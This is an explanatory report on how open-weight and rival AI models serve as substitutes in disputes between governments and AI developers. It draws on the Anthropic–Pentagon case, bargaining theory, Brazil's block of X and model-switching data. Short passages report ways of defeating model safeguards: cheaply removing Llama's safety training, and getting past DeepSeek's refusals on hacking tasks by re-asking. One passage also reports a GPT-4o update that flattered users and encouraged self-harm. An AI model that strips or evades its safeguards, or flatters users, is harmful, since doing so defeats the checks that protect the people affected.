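# Open-weight and rival models as substitutes in disputes between governments and frontier AI developers

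## Open-weight models and the disputes in which they matter

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that anyone can download and run on their own machines. Most of the strongest models are closed, meaning the company that built the model does not offer it for download and everyone else uses it on that company's terms. Governments now use closed models for work ranging from logistics to intelligence analysis, and the developers sometimes refuse government requests. How much a refusal hinders the government depends on what else it could use.

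Much of the evidence comes from two American disputes. In 2016 the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) went to court to make Apple help unlock a dead attacker's iPhone, but dropped the case after an outside party sold it a way to unlock the phone. In 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the US defence department cancelled its contracts with the AI company Anthropic and began removing the company's model, Claude, after Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

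### What weights are and what it takes to run them

A language model turns an input, such as a question, into an output by doing arithmetic with a very large set of numbers called weights. The developer sets their values by training the model on numerous examples, and the weights come to hold what the model has learned, according to a 2024 report on open models by NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency. Training is the expensive part, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Once training ends, the weights are a file, and anyone who has the file can run the model without its developer.

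Running a model takes far less computing power than training one. The software splits the input text into short pieces called tokens, uses the weights to calculate which token is likely to come next, adds that token to the text and repeats. Every step uses the weights, so the machine needs enough fast memory to hold them all. A model with 120 billion weights, roughly the size of gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI published in August 2025, fills 240 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision, can reduce that to about 60 gigabytes at half a byte per weight, usually with some loss of quality. Larger models need several specialised chips working together, and an agency with thousands of staff would need many copies running at once.

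A user who owns no such chips can rent them from a cloud company and load the weights there. This may still cost less than using a closed model. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared the cost, at advertised prices, of running a simulated cyberattack of 100 million tokens. The run cost about $85 with either of two Claude models, an estimated $46 with the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with another, DeepSeek V4-Pro. These prices don't measure the quality of the work, and DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far in the attack than GLM-5.2 did.

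Customers of a closed model never receive its weights. Their software usually sends each request over the internet to machines the developer controls, which send back the answer. Customers can run an open-weight model on their own machines, so their requests need not leave the building, which appeals strongly to anyone handling secrets.

"Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open source". Most publishers of weights withhold the training data and code, and some attach conditions, as Meta does with the restrictive licence for its Llama models. A government that downloads such a model can run and adapt it, but would struggle to rebuild it from scratch.

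### What the developer can do after the sale

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models to show that a developer who publishes weights gives up the ability to withdraw a faulty version. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do this with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people download more than 3 million times a month.

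A developer that hosts its own model has four kinds of power over a customer who has already paid. It can refuse uses through contract terms, filters that block requests, or training that makes the model decline them. It can monitor what the customer does. It can update the model, which may make it better or worse for the customer. And it can withdraw the service from one account or from everyone.

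Publishing the weights permanently ends the last three of these. The developer cannot monitor what happens on other people's machines. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes partial aids, such as fingerprints that let a developer trace a modified model back to its source, but these are harder to sustain once the weights are public. The developer can issue a corrected version, but it cannot make anyone install it, and it cannot recall the old one. Websites that host models can take a file down, which stops casual users, but copies survive elsewhere. The French company Mistral released one model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central operator.

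A developer that releases a model's weights keeps only a weak power to refuse uses of it. A licence can forbid particular uses, though NTIA noted that such terms can be hard to enforce. The released model also keeps the refusals the developer trained into it, but users can train them out. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues removed the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model for under $200 of computing. Often users don't even need to retrain the model. When DeepSeek V4-Pro declined some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

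A closed model does not always leave its developer with all four powers, and Claude is the best-documented exception. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes three layers of control on the commercial version: training that shapes the model's behaviour, safeguards that detect and sometimes stop harmful activity in real time, and a usage policy that customers accept. Claude Gov, the version for national security agencies, keeps only part of this. Its monitoring tool records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the tool cannot intervene. The usage policy for the military is purely contractual, and Anthropic can neither enforce it by technical means nor directly see how the military uses the model. Axios (2026) reported in *Anthropic: No "kill switch" for AI in classified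 settings* that the company made the same point to a federal appeals court and added that the Pentagon can test models before deploying them.

| Developer's power | Closed model on the developer's own service | Claude Gov on military systems | Downloaded open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse uses | Contract, filters, trained refusals | Contract and trained refusals | Licence and trained refusals, which the user can remove |
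| Monitor | Yes | No direct view | No |
| Update | At will | By supplying a new version, which the customer can test first | Only if the user installs the new version |
| Withdraw | At will | By ending supply; no remote shutdown | No |

Anthropic therefore kept its contract, the training already in the model, and control over the next version. Two courts differed on how much that matters. The California court found in August 2026 that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model. In September the appeals court in Washington, ruling under a different statute, upheld the government's finding that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk, meaning a supplier that endangers national security. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the majority's reasoning that the department "reasonably feared"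 Anthropic might alter Claude's design to block functions the department considered authorised. CCIA, a technology trade group, objected in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that this reasoning treats openly negotiated contract limits as if they were sabotage. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November.

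The ruling is legally disputable, but the majority was worried about a real dependence. A customer that needs better models every few months needs the developer's continued cooperation, even if its current copy would keep working.

### Governments as customers and as regulators

A government can want two different things from an AI company, and a substitute is much more useful for one than for the other.

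As a customer, the government wants a model for work such as translating documents or writing software, and it objects that the developer will not sell on acceptable terms. If another model can do the work, the government no longer has that complaint or needs the developer's consent, though the developer may lose the sale by keeping its rule.

When a government acts as a regulator, it wants the developer itself to do something, such as submit its models to testing, hand over records or delay a release. Buying from another supplier achieves none of this. Suppose a country orders a developer to let inspectors test each new model, and the developer threatens to leave instead. A good substitute helps the government only indirectly. It does not get the models tested, but the country's hospitals and firms would lose less if the developer left, so the government can more easily hold to its order.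 An open-weight substitute can also work against the regulator's purpose. If the aim was to have someone watch for misuse, switching to downloaded models leaves the country with models that nobody can centrally monitor.

The legal instrument a government uses does not reliably show whether it is acting as a customer or a regulator. The FBI's court order against Apple looked like regulation, but the FBI wanted the contents of a phone, which a third party could supply. In the Claude dispute, the government acted as both. According to the district court's order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's executives on 24 February 2026 that the department "had many other vendors to choose from". Any customer might say that, but at the end of the same meeting Hegseth threatened to use powers that no ordinary customer has. He would either designate the company a supply-chain risk and bar it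 from working with the department, its partners or any other agency, or compel it to supply Claude without restrictions under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that gives the government power over private production. The threat to compel supply is hard to reconcile with his claim about other vendors, since a buyer with an equally good alternative has little reason to force an unwilling seller.

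The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California made nearly the same distinction. It accepted that the department is free to choose its AI vendor but held that the wider penalties were unlawful.

### A rival's model or a downloaded one

A government that stops using models from a frontier developer, a company whose models are among the most capable available at the time, can switch to open-weight models or to a rival developer's models.

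A government in a dispute with one developer can buy a rival's closed model. The Pentagon already had several suppliers. Contract papers that Biddle (2026) obtained for *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* show that in July 2025 it signed deals worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A rival's model may be nearly as good as the one it replaces, or better. But the rival has the same powers over its model as the first developer, and it may not accept next year the terms it accepts today. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues, in support of the government, that a vendor's ability to "withhold, alter, or condition access" can create an operational risk even if the vendor intends no sabotage. If that is right, it applies to every closed model the Pentagon might buy. Toh and Mullins (2026),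 in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, take a more critical position but make the same point. They argue that because the military mostly rents its AI, it has limited capacity to control or oversee it, whichever company supplies it.

The alternative is an open-weight model, which frees the government from the developer's continuing control. AISI lists among the benefits of such models that a provider can neither change nor discontinue a copy already in use. The model will usually be weaker, since open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months. The government also still depends on the publisher for updates. *Project Greenhouse* (2026), which argues for models with open data and code as well as open weights, points out that the publisher may stop releasing new versions or put them under stricter terms. Users can keep the old weights and train them further, but they have fewer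 options without the original data and methods, and an organisation whose plans rely on the next free release may be unable to carry them out. The old weights also age quickly, since a year-old model in this field is well behind.

So a government that has a substitute may still be better off accepting the developer's terms, depending on how much worse the substitute is and how expensive or disruptive switching would be. Within about a day of the Pentagon's deadline, the newsletter Understanding AI advised the government to cancel the contract and switch to another provider if it disliked Anthropic's rules, but warned that rebuilding internal systems around a different model would be "a headache". Eight months later, Toh and Mullins wrote that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement.

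## How an alternative supplier changes a bargain

Bargaining theory explains why a substitute can help a government a great deal in negotiations with an AI company, or not at all. Apart from the substitute's quality, the most important factor is whether the government can use it while the talks continue or only by ending them. Economists developed the theory for bargaining over wages and prices. Much of it also applies to contracts for AI models, but it fits badly when the company objects on principle.

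### How two parties split the gains from a deal

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considered two people who can both gain by cooperating but must agree on how to share the gain. He represented each possible deal by how much each person values it, and set a few conditions on the outcome. The two never settle on a deal if another would be better for both. If their situations are identical, they do equally well. If they would pick a certain deal from a long list, they would also pick it from a shorter list that still contains it. Nash proved that the only rule that meets these conditions is to choose the deal that maximizes the product of the two people's gains.

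Each gain is the difference between what a party gets from the deal and its disagreement payoff, which is what it gets while the negotiation remains unresolved. If G and C are the shares of the government and the company, and g and c are their disagreement payoffs, the parties maximise

(G − g) × (C − c).

When the parties can divide a fixed total in any proportion, the solution is for each to receive its disagreement payoff plus an equal share of the remainder.

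Suppose a contract for an AI model creates 100 units of value, counting money, useful work and anything else the two sides care about, and the company gets nothing without it. If the government also gets nothing without the contract, each side gets 50. If the government would get 40 from a substitute when talks fail (its disagreement payoff), the two sides split the remaining 60 equally, so the government gets 70 and the company gets 30. With a substitute worth 60, the government gets 80. Each extra unit the substitute is worth adds half a unit to the government's share, even though the government signs the contract in every case and never needs the substitute.

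### When an alternative makes no difference

Nash's rule does not describe how the parties negotiate. Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, modelled negotiation as a series of alternating offers. One party proposes a division, and the other either accepts it or refuses and makes the next proposal. Both lose from delay, which gives them a reason to agree.

Suppose each party values a given amount 10 per cent less for every round it has to wait. The party making an offer only has to offer what the other could get by refusing and making its own offer one round later. If a proposer can expect x, waiting is worth 0.9x to the other party. So x = 100 − 0.9x, which gives the proposer about 52.6 and the other party 47.4. As the rounds get shorter, the advantage of going first shrinks and the split approaches 50–50.

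Suppose the government can refuse an offer and switch to a substitute worth 40. It would never do so, because it can get more than 47 by staying. The company knows this and offers nothing extra. The threat to leave isn't credible, meaning that the government would be worse off carrying it out than dropping it if the company refused to offer more. A substitute worth 60 changes the outcome, because the government would rather leave than accept 50. The company now offers 60, just enough to keep the customer, and takes the remaining 40.

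An outside option is an alternative that a party can take only by leaving the bargain. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, a survey of the field by Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), gives the general principle that an outside option is irrelevant unless it is worth more than its holder would otherwise get from the bargain. If it is worth more, the holder gets the value of the option and the other party gets the rest.

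| Value of the government's substitute | Government's share if it is a disagreement payoff | Government's share if it is an outside option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 40 | 70 | 50 |
| 60 | 80 | 60 |

Economists had often treated outside options as disagreement payoffs in Nash's formula. *An outside option experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) tested whether this was a mistake. Pairs of people bargained over money, and one person in each pair could leave for an alternative. The outside-option principle predicted their deals better than the usual approach did.

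Later evidence was less favourable. *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options* (Kahn and Murnighan, 1993) varied the cost of delay, the outside options, the chance that talks would end and which player moved first. The theory's predictions mostly failed, and many pairs wasted value they could have shared. Players without an outside option demanded more than the theory predicted, and players with one seemed to expect this. Even so, behaviour tended to differ more where the theory predicted larger differences. The theory is therefore better at predicting whether a change in the substitute helps the government than exactly how much the government will gain.

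### Using a substitute during the dispute

Binmore and colleagues note in their survey that the disagreement payoffs in wage talks during a strike are what the workers and the firm each receive while the strike lasts. A government is in a similar position if it can run a substitute during the dispute and return to the original model afterwards. For example, an agency might load a downloaded model onto its own machines on the day the developer cuts off its access. If the substitute in the example yields 40 a month, the agency receives that amount until the dispute ends. Delay then hurts the agency less, so it can hold out for 70.

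The outside-option reading fits an agency that must leave for good. It may have to cancel the contract, move its data, retrain its staff and rebuild its software before it can use the substitute. It gets nothing from the substitute while it negotiates, and it has little reason to resume talks once it has moved. In that case, a substitute worth 40 leaves the agency's share at 50.

Many agencies will fall between these cases. They might be able to switch quickly for translation, for example, but not for software built around one model. If the company keeps supplying its model under the old contract during the talks, the government's disagreement payoff is the value of that existing service, and a weaker substitute doesn't raise that payoff until the service stops.

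Talks can also end without either side choosing to end them, for instance because of an election or a court ruling. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky analysed this risk in a 1986 paper, whose approach the survey by Binmore and colleagues sets out. The government's substitute now has some effect even if the government would never choose to leave for it, because an outside event might leave the government with nothing else. Its value enters Nash's formula multiplied by

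λ / (λ + ρ),

where λ is the chance per week that an outside event ends the talks and ρ is the rate per week at which delay reduces the value of a deal. If the two are equal, a substitute worth 40 counts as a disagreement payoff of 20, and the government gets 60. If delay costs almost nothing and the risk of breakdown is all that pushes the parties to agree, the government gets close to 70.

The outcome also depends on the rules about who can leave and when. In the outside-option model, a party can leave only after hearing an offer and refusing it, so the other side always has a last chance to save the deal. According to the survey, Avner Shaked changed this rule to let a party leave as soon as the other side refused its offer. He found several possible outcomes, including some in which the other side believes a threat that the offer is final. An ultimatum with a deadline, like the Pentagon's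 to Anthropic, is closer to Shaked's version. The theory therefore doesn't rule out a government with a weak substitute winning something by such an ultimatum.

Busch and Wen (1995), in *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, also found no single predicted outcome when the payoffs during a dispute depend on what both sides do. This condition is realistic here because the company can decide whether to keep supplying its model and the government can decide how much work to move to another supplier.

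### The company's alternatives and the cost of delay

The company's alternatives work the same way. Suppose that, without the government's contract, the company could use the freed chips and staff to earn 20 units from other customers. If this is its disagreement payoff and the government's is 40, 40 units are left to split, so the government gets 60 instead of 70. If the two sides' outside options add up to more than 100, no deal can satisfy both, and they don't reach one.

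Only income that depends on losing the contract raises a company's disagreement payoff. A company that already sells to thousands of firms keeps that revenue whether or not it signs, so the revenue does not count. It does make the company more patient, which earns it a larger share in Rubinstein's model. When the rounds are very short, each party's share is inversely proportional to the rate at which it loses value by waiting. If the government loses 2 per cent a week and the company loses 1 per cent, the government gets 33 units and the company gets 67.

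A mediocre substitute can help a government that is less patient than the developer. Between equally patient parties, an outside option worth 40 out of 100 has no effect, but an impatient government that would otherwise get 33 can use it to get 40. Anthropic's Pentagon contract was small compared with its other sales, so the lost income alone gave it little reason to settle quickly. An agency whose analysts need a model every day probably can't wait as long.

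Rubinstein also looked at delay that costs each side a fixed amount per round, such as the cost of keeping staff idle. If the party making the first offer has the lower cost, it gets everything. If it has the higher cost, Binmore and colleagues explain, it gets only an amount equal to the other side's cost for one round. A real company is unlikely to concede everything because its legal costs are slightly higher. When the costs are equal, there are many possible outcomes, and some involve delay even though both sides know everything about each other, so a long dispute doesn't prove that either side has misjudged the other.

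An alternative can even hurt the party that has it. Wickelgren's *The Perverse Effects of Outside Options on Strategic Delay in Bargaining* considers a seller who doesn't know how much a buyer is willing to pay. Buyers who value the good less can show this by responding slowly. If the seller can stop bargaining and sell elsewhere, slow responses become a less useful signal, buyers who value the good highly no longer always accept at once, and the seller can end up worse off. Something similar might happen when a company needs time to show that it can't accept a term and the government can leave first.

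A government can also threaten a penalty, such as designating the company a supply-chain risk. Nash's 1950 model excludes such threats because it assumes that neither party can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. If the penalty would leave the company 30 units worse off when talks fail, and the government no worse off, the company's disagreement payoff falls to −30. A government whose substitute gives it a disagreement payoff of 40 then gets 85 units instead of 70. With the penalty but no substitute, it would get 65.

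Nash extended his theory to threatened penalties in 1953, but Binmore and colleagues point out that the result holds only if the parties can bind themselves to carry out their threats. If a court is likely to block the penalty, the company can give the threat less weight. A concession made under threat of both a penalty and a switch of supplier is therefore weak evidence of the substitute's effect.

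### Dependence that grows after the purchase

A buyer may have many possible suppliers before it signs a contract and very few a year later. In UBS's *Oliver Williamson*, the economist Oliver Hart explains this with a coal mine and a power plant. Many power companies could build a plant beside the mine, so at first there is competition. Once one has built there, it would have to ship coal from elsewhere if it fell out with the mine, and the mine has lost the other companies that might have built there. Oliver Williamson, whose theory Hart was describing, called this change the "fundamental transformation".

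*Transaction Cost Economics*, Williamson's (2009) Nobel lecture, distinguishes generic assets from assets specific to one relationship. A simple market contract usually works well for generic assets. Specific assets make the buyer and supplier depend on each other. They cannot foresee everything when they write their contract, so when something important changes, one side may exploit the other's dependence. As this risk grows, it becomes more attractive for the buyer to make the product itself.

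*Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) gives a numerical example of the danger economists call hold-up. A printer installs a press and leases its services to a publisher for $5,500 a day. The press costs $4,000 a day and running it costs another $1,500, so the printer just breaks even. The next-best customer would pay only $3,500. Once the press is in place, the publisher can find an excuse to demand a lower price, and the printer does better to accept anything above $3,500 than to change customers. The publisher can therefore take almost $2,000 a day from the printer.

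The printer can do the same to the publisher. A publisher that cannot quickly find another press loses heavily if it misses an edition, so the printer can ask for more money, perhaps by inventing a breakdown. A clear contract protects the publisher only partly. Klein and colleagues note that a threat to remove the press is credible even if it is illegal, because the publisher would suffer while the case went through the courts.

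A government agency that builds its work around one AI model is in much the same position as the newspaper. It writes software for that model, trains staff to use it and gets it approved for secret systems. Suppose the agency's outside option was worth 60 when it signed, but leaving would now cost it 30. The option is now worth only 30, so the agency's share falls from 60 to 50. If the substitute instead counts as a disagreement payoff, and the agency must still pay the 30 to use it, its share falls from 80 to 65. The developer could then add restrictions that the agency would have rejected at the start. But the developer may also have built a special version for the agency, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov. The agency could wait until that work was finished and then demand that the developer drop its restrictions.

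Buyers can protect themselves in advance. Klein and colleagues mention standby facilities that would not otherwise be worth having, and investments less tied to one supplier. An agency could keep a second model tested and approved, and write software that works with either. If these precautions cut the cost of leaving from 30 to 5, the agency's outside option rises to 55, and so does its share. It would pay up to 5 units for the precautions, even if it never left. The spending improves its bargaining position but does not increase the total value the two sides share.

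Once the government has paid the cost of switching, that cost no longer protects the old supplier. The substitute is then worth its full 60 to the government, and going back may bring new costs. A supplier that might compromise to keep the customer therefore has good reason to do so before the move begins.

### Disputes with nothing to divide

In all these examples the parties can share the value in any proportion. Nash needed a similar assumption for his proof, and he justified it by letting the parties draw lots for anything they can't split. If they can pay each other, the solution is simpler, and each makes the same money profit. Neither method helps much when a company refuses something on principle. A company that won't let its model choose targets without human approval is unlikely to let chance decide the matter, and it may not accept any fee the government would pay.

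Suppose a contract with the company's limits is worth 70 to the government and 30 to the company, and the price matters too little to affect either side's decision. Without the limits, the contract would be worth 90 to the government and −20 to the company. If the government's substitute is worth 40, the government accepts the limits. If the substitute improves to 75, the government leaves, which makes it 5 better off and the company 30 worse off. Even a perfect substitute would not make the company drop its limits, because it would rather lose the customer than sign a contract worth −20 to it.

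The result is different if the company dislikes the unrestricted contract but would still get 10 units from it. A government with a substitute worth 75 can credibly threaten to leave, and the company gives way because 10 is better than nothing. If the substitute is worth only 40, the company can safely refuse. The government wins the concession only if it prefers its substitute to the restricted contract and the company prefers the unrestricted contract to losing the customer. A better substitute can bring about only the first of these conditions. If the price does matter, the company may offer a discount instead, which saves the government money but leaves the limits in place.

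A government that can switch to another supplier can't necessarily win a concession from its current one. Switching may be enough if the government is acting only as a customer. It doesn't change the company's rule, though other companies may learn from the example.

Before it acts, a government may not know whether the company would give way. A company that would accept the unrestricted contract has reason to call its preference a principle, because a government that believed the claim would have less reason to threaten it. Binmore and colleagues follow the economist Thomas Schelling in doubting that bargainers can often bind themselves to a final position. But a company can make backing down more damaging to itself, for example by publicly promising its staff and customers that it will keep its limits, and a minister who announces a deadline does something similar. In a 1982 model by Vincent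 Crawford that the survey describes, each side takes a position before it knows how damaging it would be to back down. The talks can then fail even when a deal would have benefited both, and making it more damaging to back down doesn't necessarily make failure less likely.

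## Why leaving an AI model differs from leaving a social platform

A government's threat to change AI suppliers is credible only to the extent that the government can leave. People stay on a social platform mainly because other people are there, and no single user can pay to move everyone else. An agency is tied to an AI model mainly by the work it has built around it, which the agency can rebuild alone, though this may be expensive.

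### Network effects and switching costs

A telephone is worth little to someone whose friends don't have one. Economists call the rise in a product's value as more people use it a network effect, and Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, gave it a standard form. In their model a customer is willing to pay

r + v(y),

where r is what the product would be worth to that customer with no other users, and v(y) is the extra value of sharing it with a network of y people. Customers must guess y before they buy, and their guesses can fulfil themselves. If they expect one seller to dominate, they will pay more for its product, and it does dominate.

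The size of the network depends on whether rival products work together. When two telephone companies link their systems, their customers form one network, and those who switch companies can still call the same people. Social platforms mostly don't link their systems, so a user who leaves one loses contact with the people who stay.

According to *Coordination and Lock-In*, Farrell and Klemperer's 2007 survey of research on switching costs and network effects, a buyer faces a switching cost when it has already made an investment specific to its current seller and would have to make it again for a new one. The investment might be in equipment or in learning to use the product.

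Suppose 101 people use a platform. Each gets 10 units of value from its features and 1 unit from each of the other 100 users, for a total of 110. A new platform's features are worth 30 units to each person. If everyone moved, each person would get 130, but someone who moved alone would get only 30. A person gains by moving only after more than 40 of the other 100 have moved, so the whole group can stay on the old platform even though everyone would be better off if they all moved. Farrell and Klemperer use the term "collective switching costs" for the way people's earlier choices constrain the later choices of others.

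Suppose an agency gets 110 units of value a year from its AI model and could get 130 from another after spending 15 to switch. The agency gains by switching, regardless of what other customers do.

| Who moves | Value to one platform user | Value to the agency in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 110 | 110 |
| Only this user or agency | 30 | 115 |
| Everybody | 130 | 115 |

In a dispute, the substitute will often be the weaker model. If it is worth only 100 units a year, the agency loses 25 units in the first year and 10 in each later year. That loss may be reason enough to stay, but none of it arises because other customers keep using the original model.

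The example slightly exaggerates the agency's independence. Katz and Shapiro also describe indirect network effects, such as a popular computer attracting more software, or foreign cars selling slowly at first partly because buyers knew few garages could service them. A widely used AI model similarly has more ready-made tools and more engineers who know it, and an agency that picks an obscure substitute gives up some of this. A company might also learn from its users' data, improve its model and so attract more users. *Contested Ground* (2025), an economics consultancy's paper on competition in generative AI, finds that the market largely lacks the powerful feedback of this kind seen in search and social media.

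### Brazil's block of X

In 2024 Brazil's Supreme Court clashed with X (formerly Twitter) over orders to remove content and block certain users. On 30 August Justice Alexandre de Moraes suspended the service nationwide, citing its failure to appoint a legal representative in the country (Brazil Reports, *X unblocked in Brazil following payment of fines*, 2024). Estimates of X's Brazilian users ranged from 20 to 40 million (GigaLaw, *Supreme Court in Brazil Lifts Ban on X After Free Speech Claims*, 2024). If a large and attached user base could protect a company from a state, it would probably have protected X.

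DW's *Brazil allows Musk's X to resume services in country* (2024) reported that Elon Musk, X's owner, initially vowed not to comply with the court's orders. But by the end of September, according to the court's account in Global Voices' *Brazil's Supreme Court lifts suspension of X after Musk backs down* (2024), X had blocked the accounts and named a representative, though it had not yet proved that it had paid its fines. It then paid R$28.6 million (about $5 million), and Moraes restored the service on 8 October, 39 days after suspending it.

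Some Brazilians went to rival networks. Bluesky, which was much smaller than X, gained more than two million users in about the first week, roughly a tenth of even the lowest estimate of X's Brazilian users. People who opened a Bluesky account could still return to X afterwards.

Users' attachment to X didn't protect it, probably because a network effect only stops people from leaving one at a time, and Moraes cut off all Brazilian users at once. Those who wanted to keep in touch had to find each other elsewhere, and the longer the block lasted, the greater the risk to X that they would settle there. Angry users might have put pressure on an elected government, but Moraes, as a Supreme Court justice, was less exposed to it. X also faced fines and the loss of its business in its biggest Latin American market, so the case can't show how much the risk of losing its network mattered.

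Because the court was acting as a regulator, rival networks could help it only by making the block easier for Brazilians to bear.

### How readily users change models

Much of the public evidence on switching comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace that lets software developers send requests to hundreds of models through one connection. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, collected daily usage figures for 249 models from January to April 2025 and examined the release of three new ones. Use of each new model jumped, then steadied within a few weeks.

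Some new models gained users without visibly taking them from rivals. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell, but Fradkin saw no obvious change in the use of competing models from DeepSeek, OpenAI and Meta. Use of two new Google models grew with no visible drop for any other model, which suggests that they attracted new work.

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, extended this work to the whole of 2025 and found very fast turnover. None of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in December, which together had around 60 per cent of all usage, existed in February. Some of the movement was between companies, as Anthropic, Google and xAI each held the largest share at some point in the year. But much of it was customers moving to their supplier's next model. For example, use of Claude 3.5 fell by nearly as much as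 use of Claude 3.7 rose. A government that has upgraded from one Claude model to the next has therefore learned little about how hard it would be to leave Anthropic.

A customer that already uses two suppliers can leave one more easily, because it can shift work to the other. Fradkin found that two popular programming apps and two chat apps all sent requests to a mix of models. But each app's requests come from many people, and each person might use only one model.

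Demirer and colleagues studied firm-level data from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. The share of firms using more than one model in a month rose from about 25 per cent in mid-2023 to about 50 per cent in mid-2025. Yet most firms with several models sent over 90 per cent of their usage to one, which the researchers interpret as experimentation. OpenAI's models were the only widely used ones on Azure at the time, so many of these firms may have been trying several products from a single developer. The data don't cover what the firms bought elsewhere, and *Contested Ground* reports that businesses do deal with several providers at once, probably because earlier technology purchases left them wary of lock-in. Where they do, the second provider may get very little of the work.

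The largest study, *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), comes partly from OpenRouter itself. It analysed records of more than 100 trillion tokens, which showed the model, length and timing of each request but not its text. Open-weight models grew to about a third of usage by late 2025. The weekly share of Chinese open-weight models rose from a low of 1.2 per cent in late 2024 to nearly 30 per cent in some weeks of 2025. Some new models won a significant share within weeks, which the researchers interpret as a sign of "low switching friction".

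The researchers also found that some groups of early users stayed with a model far longer than later arrivals, apparently because it suited their needs unusually well from the start. How easily a new model attracts users is therefore a poor guide to how easily an old one loses them. The researchers work for OpenRouter, which makes its money by making models easy to swap, and for Andreessen Horowitz, an OpenRouter investor.

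Nagle and Yue (2025) show in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* that many customers keep using an AI model even when a cheaper one does better, which suggests that they face obstacles to switching. They matched OpenRouter's prices and usage from May to September 2025 with scores on public tests. Open models typically achieved about 90 per cent of the closed models' scores and cost 87 per cent less, at $0.23 per million tokens against $1.86. Closed models still handled about 80 per cent of the tokens and earned about 96 per cent of the revenue. The open model Qwen 235B, for example, beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on a science test (75 per cent to 67) and a coding test (52 to 46) at about a tenth of the price, but customers used GPT-4.1 far more.

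Nagle and Yue then compared up to 264 models and found that open models got 63 to 88 per cent less use than closed models with similar prices and scores. The difference was no longer statistically significant when they let the effect of scores differ between the two groups. They also estimated that replacing every closed model that had a better and cheaper open alternative would save customers about 70 per cent of spending, or $24.8 billion across the market in 2025. That total is a rough extrapolation, because OpenRouter handles only around 1 per cent of the market.

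Nagle and Yue list ten possible explanations for the low use of open models, including work adapted to one model, security worries and customers who haven't noticed that something better exists. Their data can't separate these explanations, so the $24.8 billion shouldn't be read as the cost of switching. Customers could also have made some of the savings by switching to newer closed models, which suggests inattention as well as a preference for closed models. The tests may also miss what customers are paying for. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* argues that many of the leading labs' advances over open models "feel totally unmeasured on public benchmarks". If so, a substitute that matches Claude on a public test could still be worse at a government agency's own work.

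More recent figures suggest that part of the reluctance to switch was only delay. In *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, Tunguz reports that open-weight models had 69.1 per cent of the OpenRouter tokens he could classify as open or closed in one snapshot. The exact shares should be treated with some caution because estimates for 2025 differ. Nagle and Yue put the open share at about 20 per cent from May to September, while Demirer and colleagues have it rising to 45 per cent in August and falling back to 25 per cent by December. Still, 69 per cent is well above any of these. It doesn't show how many existing customers moved, since new users and new kinds of work could also explain the growth.

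OpenRouter's customers chose a service whose main attraction is easy switching, but most government agencies buy very differently. Farrell and Klemperer cite a closer parallel, the economist Shane Greenstein's study of how US federal agencies bought mainframe computers in the 1970s. Greenstein found that an agency was likely to return to a vendor it already used, even after he allowed for other reasons the vendor might suit it. He suggested that switching costs were an important cause.

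### What a customer can take to another model

Language models are easier to swap than most business software because they all take in text and return text. Their instructions are in ordinary language, so a request to summarise a report does not have to be rewritten for a new model. A developer can often redirect requests to a new model by changing a few lines of code. OpenRouter redirects requests as a service for a fee of 5.5 per cent, and its customers can name a backup model to take over if their first choice fails.

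The same prompt may produce different results on a different model, however. A customer might spend months adjusting its prompts until a model gives answers in exactly the form its other software requires. A new model might leave out a heading or add a polite introduction, and the software would fail to read the answer. Nagle and Yue mention this kind of adaptation as one reason customers might stay with an expensive model. The agency can copy its prompts to the new model in minutes, but it has to test them again and rewrite those that fail.

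Agent software is harder to move to another model. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a database. Its developers add checks for the mistakes their model tends to make, and a different model makes different ones. Small differences in accuracy also add up over a long task. If any error ruins the result, a model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will complete a 50-step task about 61 per cent of the time, while one that gets each step right 97 per cent of the time will complete it about 22 per cent of the time. An agency could find that a substitute works well for answering questions but not for running its agents.

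Many AI services also store information from earlier work, such as a user's preferences or notes on a long project. If the supplier lets customers export it as text, another model can read it but may not use it in the same way.

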